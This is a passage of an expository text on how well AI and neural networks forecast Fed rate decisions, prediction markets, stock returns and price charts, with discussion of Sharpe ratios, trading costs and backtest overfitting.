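The Financial Times compared an AI system with both the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment's account of the test, the AI was about as accurate as the market, and its explanations mentioned relying heavily on market data. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI fell below 90%. The cut happened, but a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of only 0.006, where 0 is perfect. One success is therefore little evidence of skill, and evidence accumulates slowly because the Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year.

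### Why matching experts doesn't mean beating the market

A model can forecast as accurately as an expert and still lose money betting on its forecasts. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, an expert and a model both forecast 60%, and the market price implies 66%. The expert and the model have the same average Brier score, 0.22. But betting on the model's forecast means betting against the event at a market price of 66 cents, which loses an average of 4 cents a contract. Such a bet is profitable on average only if the forecast and the true chance are both above or both below the market price.

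Like share prices, prediction-market prices are hard to beat because they already combine many people's views. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowd forecasts implied, although the forecasts were systematically biased in some important areas. Good calibration still leaves room for improvement. If half of all questions resolve "yes", a forecast of 50% for every question is perfectly calibrated, but someone who can tell which questions are more likely to resolve "yes" could easily beat it.

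Most of the room for improvement is on questions where the market price is far from 0% or 100%. About half of ForecastBench's market questions were priced within five percentage points of one of those extremes, leaving little to gain. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, the simulated profits came almost entirely from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied.

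Some companies say they already make money this way. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a startup founder's claim that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. Alexander believes the claim, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results. A public record of every bet, including those made by the systems that failed, would be much better evidence.

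## Ranking stocks by next month's return

Unlike a question on a prediction market, a share price has no final outcome, so researchers have to choose what a model should predict. Most choose the share's return over a fixed period, such as the next month, and check how well the model ranks thousands of shares. In simulations covering several decades, neural networks have ranked American shares better than simpler formulas. It is much less clear how much money an investor could have made from these rankings.

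### Why researchers predict returns instead of prices

A share's return is the percentage change in its price, plus any dividends. Predicting the price itself looks much easier, but only because tomorrow's price is usually close to today's. Suppose a share moves by about $2 a day, and its price over the whole test period has a standard deviation of $20. Someone who always predicts that tomorrow's price will equal today's is typically wrong by $2, so the R² is

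1 − 2²/20² = 99%

A forecast of "no change" every day is useless to a trader, and its R² for returns is about zero, even though its predicted prices would almost match the actual prices on a chart.

Returns are also easier to compare across stocks. A $10 share and a $1,000 share can both gain 5%, so one network can learn from both. Prices can climb to levels that never appeared in the training data, while returns mostly stay in the same range.

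A single share produces only 720 monthly returns in 60 years, while 6,200 shares produce more than four million. The shares' common movement makes these examples less informative than their number suggests, but ranking removes much of it. Ranking also protects an investor, who can buy the shares at the top of the list, bet against those at the bottom and lose little when the whole market falls. (Predicting the market as a whole is a separate problem, with far fewer examples.)

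### Early attempts

In 2013, Takeuchi and Lee pointed out that deep learning had mostly succeeded at tasks people find easy, such as recognising images, whereas people find share returns hard to predict too. They trained an early kind of deep network to predict from past returns whether a share would beat the median share over the following month. Half of all shares beat the median in any month, so the accuracy to beat is always 50%.

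*Deep learning with long short-term memory networks for financial market predictions* (Fischer and Krauss, 2017) used the same kind of label for the next day instead of the next month. Its long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network that updates an internal memory with each new input. For each share in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, the network's only input was the last 240 daily returns.

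They trained a network on about three years of data, tested it on the following year, then moved forward a year and started again. They simulated daily trades from December 1992 to October 2015, buying the ten shares the network rated most likely to beat the median and shorting the ten it rated least likely to. Shorting a share means borrowing and selling it in the hope of buying it back at a lower price.

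The network was right about 54.3% of the shares it picked. Its portfolio earned 0.46% a day before trading costs, compared with 0.43% for a random forest, 0.32% for a standard deep network and 0.26% for logistic regression, a simple linear method. Fischer and Krauss assumed that each purchase or sale costs 0.05% of its value. Replacing both halves of the portfolio every day takes four trades, which cost 0.20% in total and reduced the network's daily return to 0.26%.

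Much of what the network had learned was short-term reversal, a pattern economists had described in 1990. It tended to buy shares that had just fallen sharply and short those that had just risen. Fischer and Krauss turned this into a simple rule based on the last five days, which earned 0.23% a day before costs and 0.03% after. The rule accounted for just over half of the variation in the network's returns.

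The profits also shrank over time. They were very large in the 1990s and smaller in the 2000s, and from 2010 to 2015 the network roughly broke even after costs. Fischer and Krauss suggest that this happened because more professionals adopted such strategies. They also note that LSTMs were introduced in 1997 but became practical only in the late 2000s, when researchers began to train networks on graphics chips. Most of the simulated profits therefore came from years before the strategy was practical.

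Döbelt (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series*, extended the test to the end of 2024. No year after 2008 came close to the returns of the late 1990s, though 2020 was a partial exception. Döbelt also criticised the original study because the inputs for its first test days included returns from the training period. This probably matters little, since a real trader would have known those returns by then.

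### Gu, Kelly and Xiu's test

In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2018; journal version 2020), Gu, Kelly and Xiu ran the monthly test that many later studies use as their benchmark. The test covered nearly 30,000 American stocks from 1957 to 2016, with an average of more than 6,200 each month.

For each share, they collected 94 characteristics that earlier researchers had linked to returns, such as the company's market value, the share's recent returns and how much its price fluctuates. They replaced each value with the share's rank that month, on a scale from −1 to 1. They also used eight measures of the economy and the market, such as the interest rate on short-term government debt. The 920 inputs were the 94 characteristics, the 752 products of each characteristic and each of the eight measures, and 74 industry indicators.

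Companies publish their accounts months after the period they cover, so using the figures as soon as the period ends would create look-ahead bias. Gu and colleagues therefore waited at least four months before using quarterly figures and at least six before using annual ones.

To forecast returns in 1987, they trained each model on data from 1957 to 1974 and used data from 1975 to 1986 to choose its settings. For 1988, the training data ran to 1975 and the validation data from 1976 to 1987. They repeated this every year through 2016, which gave 30 years of out-of-sample forecasts. The network that made the 2016 forecasts was trained on data that ended in 2003, so the patterns it learned could only help if they had lasted for more than a decade.

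The networks were small. The largest had five hidden layers (the layers between the inputs and the forecast). The one with three hidden layers had 32, 16 and 8 units in them and about 30,000 weights, compared with 22 million in Poplin's network for retinal photographs. Like Poplin's team, the researchers averaged several networks' forecasts and stopped training early. They also penalised large weights.

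The three-layer network had the highest monthly R², at 0.40%. Ordinary linear regression with all 920 inputs scored −3.46%, much worse than forecasting zero for every share, because it fitted so much noise. A regression with only three inputs (company size, the ratio of accounting value to market value, and the past year's return) scored 0.16%.

These scores compare each forecast with a forecast of zero return above the risk-free rate. Gu and colleagues chose this benchmark because an individual share's average past return predicts its future return so poorly that using it as the benchmark would have raised every model's R² by about three percentage points.

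Even so, part of the 0.40% may have nothing to do with ranking. If shares beat the risk-free rate by 0.7% a month on average, and individual monthly returns have a standard deviation of 15%, then forecasting 0.7% for every share gives an R² of about (0.7/15)² = 0.2% without ranking the shares at all. This is one reason to look at portfolios as well as R².

### What the network used

Much the same characteristics mattered most in all the models. Recent price changes came first, including short-term reversal and momentum (the tendency of shares that did well over the past year to keep doing well). Next came measures of how easily investors can trade a share, such as company size and trading volume, followed by measures of risk, such as volatility.

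The network's advantage came mainly from combining these characteristics. When Gu and colleagues let each input have a curved effect but not interact with other inputs, R² was only 0.19%. In the three-layer network, short-term reversal was strongest among small companies and momentum among large ones. A formula that adds up separate effects can't represent this, because a recent price fall changes its prediction by the same amount for every company.

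Gu's network learned how to weigh characteristics that people had spent decades discovering, whereas the retina network found an unknown pattern in raw photographs. The three-input regression reasonably approximates what people could do with that knowledge using a simple formula.

### Measuring the value of a ranking

Gu and colleagues simulated a portfolio based on each model's forecasts. At the end of every month they ranked all the shares by forecast, bought the top tenth and shorted the bottom tenth. In the main version they weighted the shares by company market value. With the four-layer network's forecasts, the top tenth returned 1.75% a month on average and the bottom tenth lost 0.52%, so the portfolio earned about 2.3% a month.

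Investors can raise their average return by taking more risk, for example by borrowing money to make larger bets. The Sharpe ratio adjusts for this by dividing the average return above the risk-free rate by the volatility, which is the standard deviation of the return. Shorting funds this portfolio's purchases, so there is no risk-free rate to subtract, and the monthly ratio is 2.26/5.80, or 0.39. Over a year, the average return is 12 times the monthly figure, but the volatility is only √12 times as large because good and bad months partly cancel out. The yearly ratio is therefore 0.39 × √12, or 1.35.

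Holding the S&P 500 over the same 30 years gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.51. If yearly returns followed a bell curve, a strategy with a ratio of 0.51 would do worse than the risk-free rate in about three years out of ten, and one with a ratio of 1.35 in about one year out of eleven. Extreme losses are more common in real returns than a bell curve predicts. The four-layer network's portfolio lost 33% in its worst month, about six standard deviations below its average.

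| Model | R² (monthly) | Sharpe ratio (yearly) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 3 inputs | 0.16% | 0.61 |
| Linear regression, 920 inputs, with penalties on the weights | 0.11% | 0.39 |
| Random forest | 0.33% | 0.98 |
| Neural network, 1 hidden layer | 0.33% | 1.17 |
| Neural network, 2 hidden layers | 0.39% | 1.16 |
| Neural network, 3 hidden layers | 0.40% | 1.20 |
| Neural network, 4 hidden layers | 0.39% | 1.35 |
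| Neural network, 5 hidden layers | 0.36% | 1.15 |

A high Sharpe ratio can still come from something an investor could get cheaply elsewhere. Many funds will hold small companies or recent winners for a low fee, so buying such shares takes no special skill. Researchers separate this part of the return with a regression:

return = alpha + b₁ × (market return) + b₂ × (return of small companies minus large ones) + … + noise

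The terms after alpha are the portfolio's factor exposure, the part of its return that comes from holding the market or a common style. Alpha is the average return left over, which investors use to measure skill.

Gu and colleagues calculated each portfolio's alpha, the return not explained by six factors: the market, company size, valuation, profitability, investment, and momentum. The three-input regression's portfolio earned 0.94% a month, but its alpha was only 0.39%, so most of its return came from exposure to the factors. The four-layer network's portfolio earned 2.26% a month, with an alpha of 1.76%.

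Alpha depends on which factors the researcher includes. Short-term reversal is a well-known pattern, but it isn't one of the six factors, so any return from it counts as alpha here. Alpha can also be a reward for a risk that none of the six factors measures. Gu and colleagues describe their forecasts as estimates of risk premiums, which are consistent with the efficient market hypothesis.

### How an R² of 0.4% can matter

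An R² of 0.4% means a correlation of √0.004, or about 0.063, between forecasts and returns. By the formula used earlier for share forecasts, this gets the direction right about 52% of the time. A single bet with such a small edge is almost worthless, but an investor can make a lot of bets. Richard Grinold, an investment researcher, published a rule for this in 1989:

yearly ratio ≈ skill × √(number of independent bets a year)

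Skill is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The ratio is the average gain divided by its volatility, as in the Sharpe ratio.

If forecasts and returns are measured in standard deviations, and an investor sizes each bet in proportion to its forecast, the average gain per bet equals the correlation, 0.063. Luck typically moves the result of each bet by about 1 in either direction. Over N independent bets, the average gains add up to 0.063 × N, but the effect of luck grows only to about √N because good and bad luck partly cancel. Dividing the total gain by the effect of luck gives the rule, 0.063 × √N.

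Betting on one share every month makes 12 bets a year and gives a ratio of 0.22. Betting on 100 shares every month makes 1,200 bets, and the ratio is

0.063 × √1,200 ≈ 2.2

This would be four times as good as the S&P 500's ratio, from forecasts that are wrong 48% of the time.

But the bets aren't independent. Shares in the same industry move together, and a network that likes one oil company will often like others. If any two of the n bets in a month have a correlation of c, they are worth about as much as

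n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent bets. With a correlation of only 0.02, 100 bets are worth 34 and the yearly ratio falls from 2.2 to about 1.3. With a correlation of 0.1 they are worth nine, and the ratio is about 0.7. Adding more shares doesn't solve the problem. At a correlation of 0.02, even an unlimited number of bets is worth only 50 independent ones.

In Gu's results, the top and bottom tenths together contained more than 1,200 shares, so the rule would give a ratio of 7.7 if the bets were independent. The four-layer network's ratio was 1.35, which the rule would give for about 38 independent bets a month. Correlation between shares probably explains only part of the gap. Investing in proportion to market value also makes the result depend mostly on the largest companies, and a skill of 0.063 is too high if some of the R² comes from the general rise in share prices.

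### Small companies and trading costs

The portfolio's Sharpe ratio rises to 2.45 with the same amount of money in every stock. But that means investing as much in a tiny company as in a giant one, and an investor can't buy much of a tiny company's stock without pushing up its price. When Gu and colleagues left out the smallest companies, the ratio fell to 1.69.

In *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, Avramov, Cheng and Metzker argue that deep learning strategies make much of their profit from shares that are hard to trade. They found that profits fell considerably when they excluded tiny companies, companies in financial distress or periods when the market was very volatile. Reasonable trading costs reduced the profits further because the strategies replaced their holdings often.

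This seems to conflict with a result from Gu and colleagues. Their three-layer network had a higher R² for the 1,000 largest companies (0.70%) than for the 1,000 smallest (0.45%), which reassured them that it wasn't just exploiting shares that are hard to trade. But large companies' shares are less volatile, so just predicting that shares tend to rise gives a higher R² on them. A network can therefore have a higher R² on large companies and still make more money from ranking small ones.

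Gu and colleagues reported returns before trading costs, but we can roughly estimate the effect of those costs from their figures. The four-layer network's portfolio replaced nearly two-thirds of its holdings each month (a turnover of 127%, where 200% would mean replacing every share). An investor who bought $1 of shares and shorted another $1 would have to trade about $2.54 of shares a month. If each trade cost 0.25% of its value, costs would lower the monthly return by 0.63 percentage points and the Sharpe ratio from 1.35 to about 1.0. At 0.5% a trade, the ratio would be about 0.6, close to that of the S&P 500.

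Costs also rise with the amount invested because large orders move prices, an effect that a simulation can only roughly estimate. Short sellers must pay to borrow shares, and they pay more when many other investors want to short the same shares.

### Trying many models

Testing many trading rules on the same past data and picking the best one leads to backtest overfitting. (A backtest simulates how a trading rule would have done on past data.) Luck typically moves a yearly Sharpe ratio measured over T years by about 1/√T, or 0.32 over ten years. Over ten years, the best of 100 worthless rules would then have a ratio of about 0.8 on average, and the best of 1,000 about 1.0, so both would look better than the S&P 500.

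A longer test reduces the danger. Over 30 years, the best of 1,000 worthless rules would have a ratio of only about 0.6, so such luck can't explain a ratio of 1.35. Gu and colleagues also chose their network sizes in advance and reported the results for every model. When they picked one model each year by its results on the validation data, as an investor could have done at the time, the ratio was 1.23. Only a small part of the 1.35 therefore comes from picking the best network afterwards.

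Their evidence that networks forecast individual returns more accurately than the three-input regression is weaker. The three-layer network's lead was statistically significant when tested alone, but not after they corrected for comparing each model with 12 others.

Hindsight in the choice of inputs can bias a test even when the model is chosen carefully. Gu and colleagues cite one count of 330 predictors in published or circulated research, and note that researchers presumably tested many others that failed and went unreported. Most predictors were published because they worked in past data, so a test that uses them on the same decades isn't fully out of sample, even if the network never sees the test years during training.

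### Predictors that nobody knew about yet

Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, tried to measure how much this hindsight matters. They give the example of asset growth, the rate at which a company's total assets grow. Research published in the 2000s showed that it predicts returns, but Gu's network could use it from 1987. Economists published even the two best-known price patterns after the test began: short-term reversal in 1990 and momentum in 1993. Some traders may have known about them earlier.

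Li and colleagues had a computer combine items from companies' accounts in every way their rules allowed, rather than choosing published predictors. This produced more than 18,000 signals. Their test began in 1987, when an investor could have generated the same signals without knowing which would work. Their main model was boosted regression trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. As in Gu's study, they bought the shares with the highest forecasts and shorted those with the lowest. In a separate experiment, they replaced the accounting signals with each share's monthly returns over the past ten years, leaving out the most recent month.

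| Inputs | Amount invested in each share | Return per month | After trading costs | Sharpe ratio (before costs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting signals | Equal | 0.95% | 0.73% | 1.02 |
| Accounting signals | By market value | 0.40% | 0.25% | 0.30 |
| Past returns | Equal | 1.38% | −0.97% | 1.04 |
| Past returns | By market value | 0.78% | −0.29% | 0.46 |

These ratios are much lower than Gu's 2.45 and 1.35. The strategies based on past returns lost money after costs. There was only weak evidence that the accounting signals worked for large companies, which big investors prefer. Neural networks did even worse than the trees with these signals, and their returns were not statistically significant in portfolios weighted by market value.

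Li and colleagues checked that their models weren't simply worse than Gu's. When they used the published predictors from Gu's study, the trees' equally weighted portfolio earned 3.57% a month, in line with Gu's results. Without short-term reversal, it still earned 3.04%, so reversal doesn't explain most of the difference either.

Hindsight doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Li and colleagues tested accounting signals and past returns separately, but an investor in 1987 could have combined them with each other and with trading volume and volatility. Gu's network got much of its strength from combining different kinds of information. A skilled investor at the time would probably have done better than Li's strategies and worse than Gu's network.

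### Whether deeper networks help

Gu's networks had their highest R² with three hidden layers, and Li also got better results from shallow networks than from deep ones. In image recognition, deeper networks usually do better. Gu and colleagues suggest that depth helps less in finance because there is too little data and too much noise. They judge the amount of data by comparing the number of inputs with the number of months, rather than the number of examples, because shares that move together in the same month add little information.

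Peng and Wang (2026), in *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing*, offer a different explanation, which is that ordinary deep networks are hard to train. In principle a deep network can do anything a shallow one can, because its extra layers could pass their input on unchanged. But noisy data makes it hard for training to find weights that do this.

In an ordinary network, each layer replaces the previous layer's output h with a new one, g(h). In a residual network, a design that engineers first used for images, the layer adds a correction instead:

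new output = h + g(h)

If a layer can't improve on the previous layer's output, training only needs to push g towards zero for that output to pass through unchanged. Later layers can then keep a useful ranking from the early layers and make small improvements to it.

Peng and Wang tested this on American shares, using 153 company characteristics and eight measures of the economy. Their data ran from 1963 to 2023, and their forecasts began in 1987. They compared residual networks with otherwise identical ordinary ones. The table gives yearly Sharpe ratios for portfolios weighted by market value.

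| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.84 | 0.89 |
| Residual network | 1.92 | 2.07 |

Extra depth halved the ordinary network's ratio but slightly improved the residual network's. Peng and Wang report that the deep residual network still outperforms the deep ordinary one after accounting for trading costs and after excluding extremely large and small companies. Both kinds of network had the same data, so a lack of data can't be the only reason ordinary networks get worse with depth.

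The evidence that depth helps is weaker. The residual network's Sharpe ratio rose by only 0.15, and over 37 years luck typically moves a single Sharpe ratio by about 0.18. The shallow and deep versions probably hold many of the same shares, so luck changes the difference between their ratios by less than that, but it could still account for much of the gain. All four networks also used characteristics that researchers mostly identified after the test period began, so hindsight probably inflates their ratios.

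## Reading price charts

Gu's network used 920 numbers per share, which no investor could take in at a glance. Price charts allow a more direct comparison because people and networks can both use the same picture. Technical analysts, or chartists, forecast a share's price from patterns in its past prices and trading volume. If the weak form of the efficient market hypothesis is right, they can't earn excess returns this way.

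The early evidence was against chartists, who use charts of past prices to predict future ones. *Predicting Stock Market Trends Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Özkul, 2026) describes a 1933 test of William Peter Hamilton, a leading chartist, whose forecasts from 1904 to 1929 did worse than holding shares. In 1992, researchers found that moving averages (the average price over a set number of recent days) had helped to predict 90 years of American share prices, but a 1999 study found that these rules stopped working on new data.

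### Testing the textbook patterns

Chartists are hard to test partly because they don't always agree on what a chart shows. The best-known pattern, "head and shoulders", has three peaks with the highest in the middle, and chartists take it as a sign that a rise is over. In *Foundations of Technical Analysis* (2000), Lo, Mamaysky and Wang wrote exact rules for this and nine other patterns. For head and shoulders, the two outer peaks must be within 1.5% of their average, and the two troughs within 1.5% of theirs.

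Their software first smoothed each price series by averaging nearby days, so that tiny wiggles didn't count as peaks. The professional chartists they consulted thought the standard statistical method smoothed too much, so the researchers averaged over 30% of the width it recommended. The software then searched every 38-day stretch of prices for the patterns. It waited three days after a pattern was complete, to allow time for someone to notice it, and recorded the next day's return.

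They ran this on samples of US shares from 1962 to 1996 and checked whether returns after a pattern were distributed differently from returns in general. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, reports that the distributions differed for seven of the ten patterns on the New York and American stock exchanges and for all ten on Nasdaq.

Lo and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the patterns made money. A pattern followed by unusually large moves in both directions would pass their test, but a trader couldn't use it to decide whether to buy or sell. CXO Advisory also cites a study by Carol Osler in which trading on head-and-shoulders patterns lost money on average.

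Candlestick charts did worse. A candlestick summarises one day's trading. A bar runs from the opening price to the closing price, white if the price rose and black if it fell, and thin lines extend to the day's high and low. Chartists name many shapes and sequences, such as "three white soldiers" for three strong rises in a row.

*Thresholded ConvNet ensembles* (Ghoshal and Roberts, 2020) tested 24 candlestick patterns on companies in the S&P 500 from 1994 to 2015. Of the 16 patterns that last two or three days, 14 made no significant difference to the next day's median return. Six of the eight single-day patterns did make a difference, but for the two strongest, it was in the opposite direction to the one expected. In a dragonfly doji, the share opens and closes near the day's high, which is supposed to signal a rise. After the closest 1% of matches, the next day's return averaged 0.26 percentage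 points below normal. After the mirror image, the gravestone doji, which is supposed to signal a fall, the return was 0.22 points above normal.

They also trained neural networks to predict whether a share would rise the next day. A network given 20 days of raw prices was right 50.6% of the time on later data. Given scores for how well the prices matched the single-day patterns instead, it was right 49.8% of the time, no better than guessing. Networks that learned their own patterns did modestly better than either.

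Ghoshal and Roberts suggest that the candlestick patterns may have worked until too many traders used them. That is possible, but their data starts in 1994, so it can't show whether the patterns worked before then.

### The financial Turing test

Some economists have argued that people can't tell a real price chart from a random one. In an earlier test, 12 business professors tried to pick out the real share prices from six charts, three of them random. Their accuracy was 55.6%, not significantly better than guessing.

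*Is It Real, or Is It Randomized?* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2010) turned the task into an online game. Players saw two moving charts. One replayed real prices of an asset such as gold or the Nasdaq index, and the other used the same price changes in a random order. Players clicked on the chart they thought was real and immediately learned whether they were right. They saw about 35 pairs for each of eight assets and could practise beforehand.

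The 78 players made 8,015 guesses and did better than chance on every asset. Those who worked in finance were right 73.6% of the time and everyone else 72.2%, so professional experience hardly mattered. Some assets were much harder than others. Players were right only 55.6% of the time on the exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars, the same rate as the professors.

The researchers think feedback was crucial, because real prices looked smoother than shuffled ones for some assets and rougher for others, and players couldn't know which without seeing some answers. The direct evidence that players learned during the game is weaker. In a second experiment, reported in *What do humans perceive in asset returns?* (2014), accuracy rose between the first and last fifth of guesses for seven of the eight assets but fell from 79% to 59% for the other. Across all eight, it rose only from 64%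 to 66%. Players had to practise before this version, so they may already have done most of their learning.

### Why spotting a real chart isn't forecasting

Suppose a share moves by 2% a day in some months and by 0.5% a day in others, and a coin flip decides the direction every day. The real chart will have volatile periods and calm ones, while shuffling the daily moves spreads the large ones more evenly. Anyone could learn to tell the real chart from the shuffled one, even though it is impossible to predict whether the share will rise tomorrow.

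*Some Hypotheses about ARORA, the Financial Turing Test* (Burns, 2010) suggests that players do use changes in texture like these, but Burns's main clue was smoothness, which means that a rise tends to follow a rise. Smoothness helps only slightly with forecasting. If the correlation between one price change and the next is 0.1, someone who knows this can predict the direction of the next move 53% of the time, by the formula used earlier for share forecasts. But a player who sees 500 price changes can combine the evidence from all of them. The measured correlation in each chart typically differs from the true one by about 1/√500, or 0.045, so the real chart would have the higher measured correlation about 94% of the time.

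The 2014 experiment included a harder test, in which the fake series matched the real one's average, volatility and correlation between successive changes. Players still beat chance convincingly on five of the eight assets, so they were using something besides that correlation. But the fake changes followed a bell curve, and real prices make extreme moves more often than a bell curve predicts, so players may simply have noticed those moves.

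### Turning prices into pictures

Kelly and Xiu, who had worked with Gu on the monthly ranking test, later trained networks on the charts themselves. Jiang, Kelly and Xiu (2021), in *(Re-)Imag(in)ing Price Trends*, which a journal published in 2023, let the network find whatever patterns best predicted returns. Dixon and Zeng (2024), in *How does Convolutional Neural Network (CNN) predict stock returns?*, rebuilt the system and describe how it works:

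1. Software draws the last 5, 20 or 60 days of a share's prices in white on black. Each day takes up three columns of pixels: a dot for the opening price, a vertical bar from the day's low to its high, and a dot for the closing price. The picture also includes a moving average and, at the bottom, bars for trading volume. A five-day picture is only 15 pixels wide and 32 high.
2. The software scales the prices to fit the picture, so shares with the same percentage moves look alike whatever their price.
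3. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and calculates how well each part matches them. Later layers look for combinations of these matches.
4. The network gives a probability that the share's return over the next 5, 20 or 60 days will be positive.
5. The training software compares this with what happened. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. If the network says 55%, the penalty is 0.60 if the share rises and 0.80 if it falls.

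A candlestick pattern is in effect a filter drawn by hand, whereas here training sets the filters using outcome labels, without a chartist's opinion.

The networks were trained on data from 1993 to 2000 and tested on data from 2001 to 2019. Economists had already published research on momentum and short-term reversal before the test period began, so hindsight about those patterns is less of a problem than in Gu's test. But few investors could have trained such a network in 2001.

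In *Machine-assisted Stock Price Pattern Analysis*, LeCompte reports that the networks correctly predicted the direction of the next month's return 52% to 53% of the time. That was better than short-term reversal and about the same as momentum. Buying the top tenth of shares and shorting the bottom tenth each month gave a Sharpe ratio of up to 2.5 with equal amounts in each share, but only 0.6 when larger companies got more money.

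The results were much stronger over a week. The table shows yearly figures, before trading costs, from Dixon and Zeng's version, which used five-day pictures. Weekly reversal means buying the past week's worst performers and shorting its best.

| | Equal amounts: return | Equal amounts: Sharpe ratio | By market value: return | By market value: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 80% | 7.18 | 23% | 1.57 |
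| Weekly reversal | 59% | 3.15 | 25% | 1.10 |

A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 7 would almost never have a losing quarter, and according to Dixon and Zeng, Jiang's team concedes that such returns might not be achievable in practice. In the portfolios weighted by market value, the simple reversal rule earned slightly more than the network, but with more risk.

Jiang and colleagues also found that a network trained on daily charts made similarly strong predictions from charts that covered longer periods, and that patterns learned from American shares worked equally well in other countries. This makes it less likely that the network had memorised chance patterns in the American market of the 1990s. Reusing a trained network could also help in countries with too little data to train one from scratch.

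### What the network saw

Jiang and colleagues describe the patterns as largely distinct from known trend signals. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard measures of past price changes, risk and ease of trading together explain only about 10% of the variation in the network's forecasts.

Dixon and Zeng found a more familiar pattern when they averaged the pictures of the shares that the network rated highest and lowest. The highest-rated shares had typically fallen over the week and closed very low on the last day, while the lowest-rated ones had risen and closed very high. Four simple measurements of the week's return and the last day's price and volume explained 31% of the variation in the network's weekly forecasts. Portfolios based on those measurements explained 73% of the variation in the returns of the network's portfolio.

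The 10% and the 73% are compatible. The standard measures mostly leave out where a share closed on the last day, which is the most important of the four measurements. A portfolio of hundreds of shares also averages out much of what is peculiar to each forecast, so its returns are easier to explain than the forecasts.

So the network had learned a sharper version of short-term reversal, but it also forecast that some trends would continue. About 24% of the shares in its top tenth had risen over the past week, and a pure reversal rule wouldn't pick those. Dixon and Zeng tested the two kinds of forecast separately. With a one-week holding period, a portfolio that bet on reversals earned 105% a year before costs, and one that bet on trends continuing earned 42%.

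The importance of the closing price also helps explain the candlestick results. Ghoshal and Roberts found six single-day patterns that mattered. Returns were below average after the three with a close near the day's high and above average after the three with a close near the low. Chartists were looking at an informative feature, but they read the dragonfly and the gravestone backwards.

Part of the effect may be an illusion. A closing price is normally the price of the day's last trade, which is slightly lower if the last trader was rushing to sell than if they were rushing to buy. A small company's share can therefore seem to close low and recover the next day, even though nobody could profit from it. This can't explain the whole effect, because LeCompte reports that the results generally held up when investors waited a week before acting on the forecasts.

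Chicago Booth, Xiu's business school, quotes Xiu as saying of the findings, "This justifies what technical traders do." It would be fairer to say that the findings justify looking at charts but don't support the particular shapes chartists look for.

### Searching for similar charts

Chen and colleagues built a system that relies on what happened after similar charts, as chartists say they do. It takes a share's 20-day chart, finds the 1,000 most similar charts in a library that goes back to 1993, and averages the returns over the five days after each one.

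A network has to judge which charts are similar. The first network tested had been trained only on ordinary images. Even so, buying the top tenth of shares and shorting the bottom tenth gave a Sharpe ratio of 2.81 from 2001 to 2025, with equal amounts in each share and before costs. The network was then trained further on charts from the 1990s to treat two charts as similar if similar returns had followed them. This raised the ratio to 6.37, compared with 4.46 for Jiang's network over the same years.

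No person could search a memory of this size, and the size affects performance. When the system could search only a share's own past charts, its ratio fell to 1.38. Its forecasts relied less on textbook patterns such as breakouts than on shapes the researchers found by examining the network.

The system also tended to buy shares that had just fallen. Sell orders had outnumbered buy orders in the week before, and this reversed over the following month as prices partly recovered. Chen and colleagues think that people who needed to sell quickly had pushed prices too low. If so, part of the profit is payment for buying when others are in a hurry to sell.

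### After trading costs

A portfolio that changes every week is expensive to run. Chen and colleagues assumed costs of 0.1% per trade for the largest companies and 0.2% for the rest. These costs cut their system's annual return from 85% to 55% and its Sharpe ratio from 6.37 to 4.12.

If Jiang's network trades about as often, trading costs would take a similar 30 percentage points off the 80% in the table. At 0.1% per trade, costs would take about 15 points off the 23% for the portfolio weighted by market value. That would leave about 8% a year and a Sharpe ratio of roughly 0.55, close to what the S&P 500 earned in Gu's test.

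The larger profits come from shares that are hard to trade. Chen and colleagues sorted shares into five groups by how difficult it is to trade on their mispricing, using measures such as company size and the fee for borrowing shares to short. Before costs, their system returned 119% a year in the hardest group and 14% in the easiest. Weekly trading would cost about as much as that 14% return, even at 0.1% per trade. Holding shares for four weeks reduces trading by about 70%, but the forecasts are less useful over longer periods.

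### Whether indicators help

Many chartists add technical indicators to their charts, such as moving averages or the relative strength index, which measures the speed and persistence of recent price moves. These are calculations from the same prices, so they can't add information, but they might make a pattern easier for a network to find.

Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?*, tested this on 1,707 Chinese shares. They trained networks on 20-day windows to predict the direction of the next five days' return, and tested them on data from 2021 to 2025. Each group of indicators was profitable on its own before costs, but adding them to the candlestick charts did not systematically improve returns or Sharpe ratios. This held for a convolutional network given images and for three other models given the same data as numbers. The only significant gains came when an LSTM also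 received trading volume, which is new information, unlike the indicators. The portfolio based only on candlestick charts still made money after costs of 0.1% per trade.

None of these studies compared chartists' forecasts with a network's on the same charts, so they can't show how large the network's lead is. They do show that chartists' poor record was weak evidence that charts contain no predictive information. Chartists who relied on their own experience could hardly have learned a signal that is right only 53% of the time, whereas the networks could learn from millions of charts. Much of what the networks found was a more precise form of short-term reversal.

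## Predicting the whole market next month and single prices seconds ahead

The networks that read price charts had millions of examples because they pooled thousands of shares. Someone forecasting the whole American market a month ahead has only one market to learn from, and a century of it contains just 1,200 monthly returns. A stock exchange records millions of orders a day, which traders can use to forecast a single price over the next few seconds. Networks have done much better at these short forecasts than at monthly ones, though a correct short forecast is often worth less than the cost of trading on it.

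### More weights than observations

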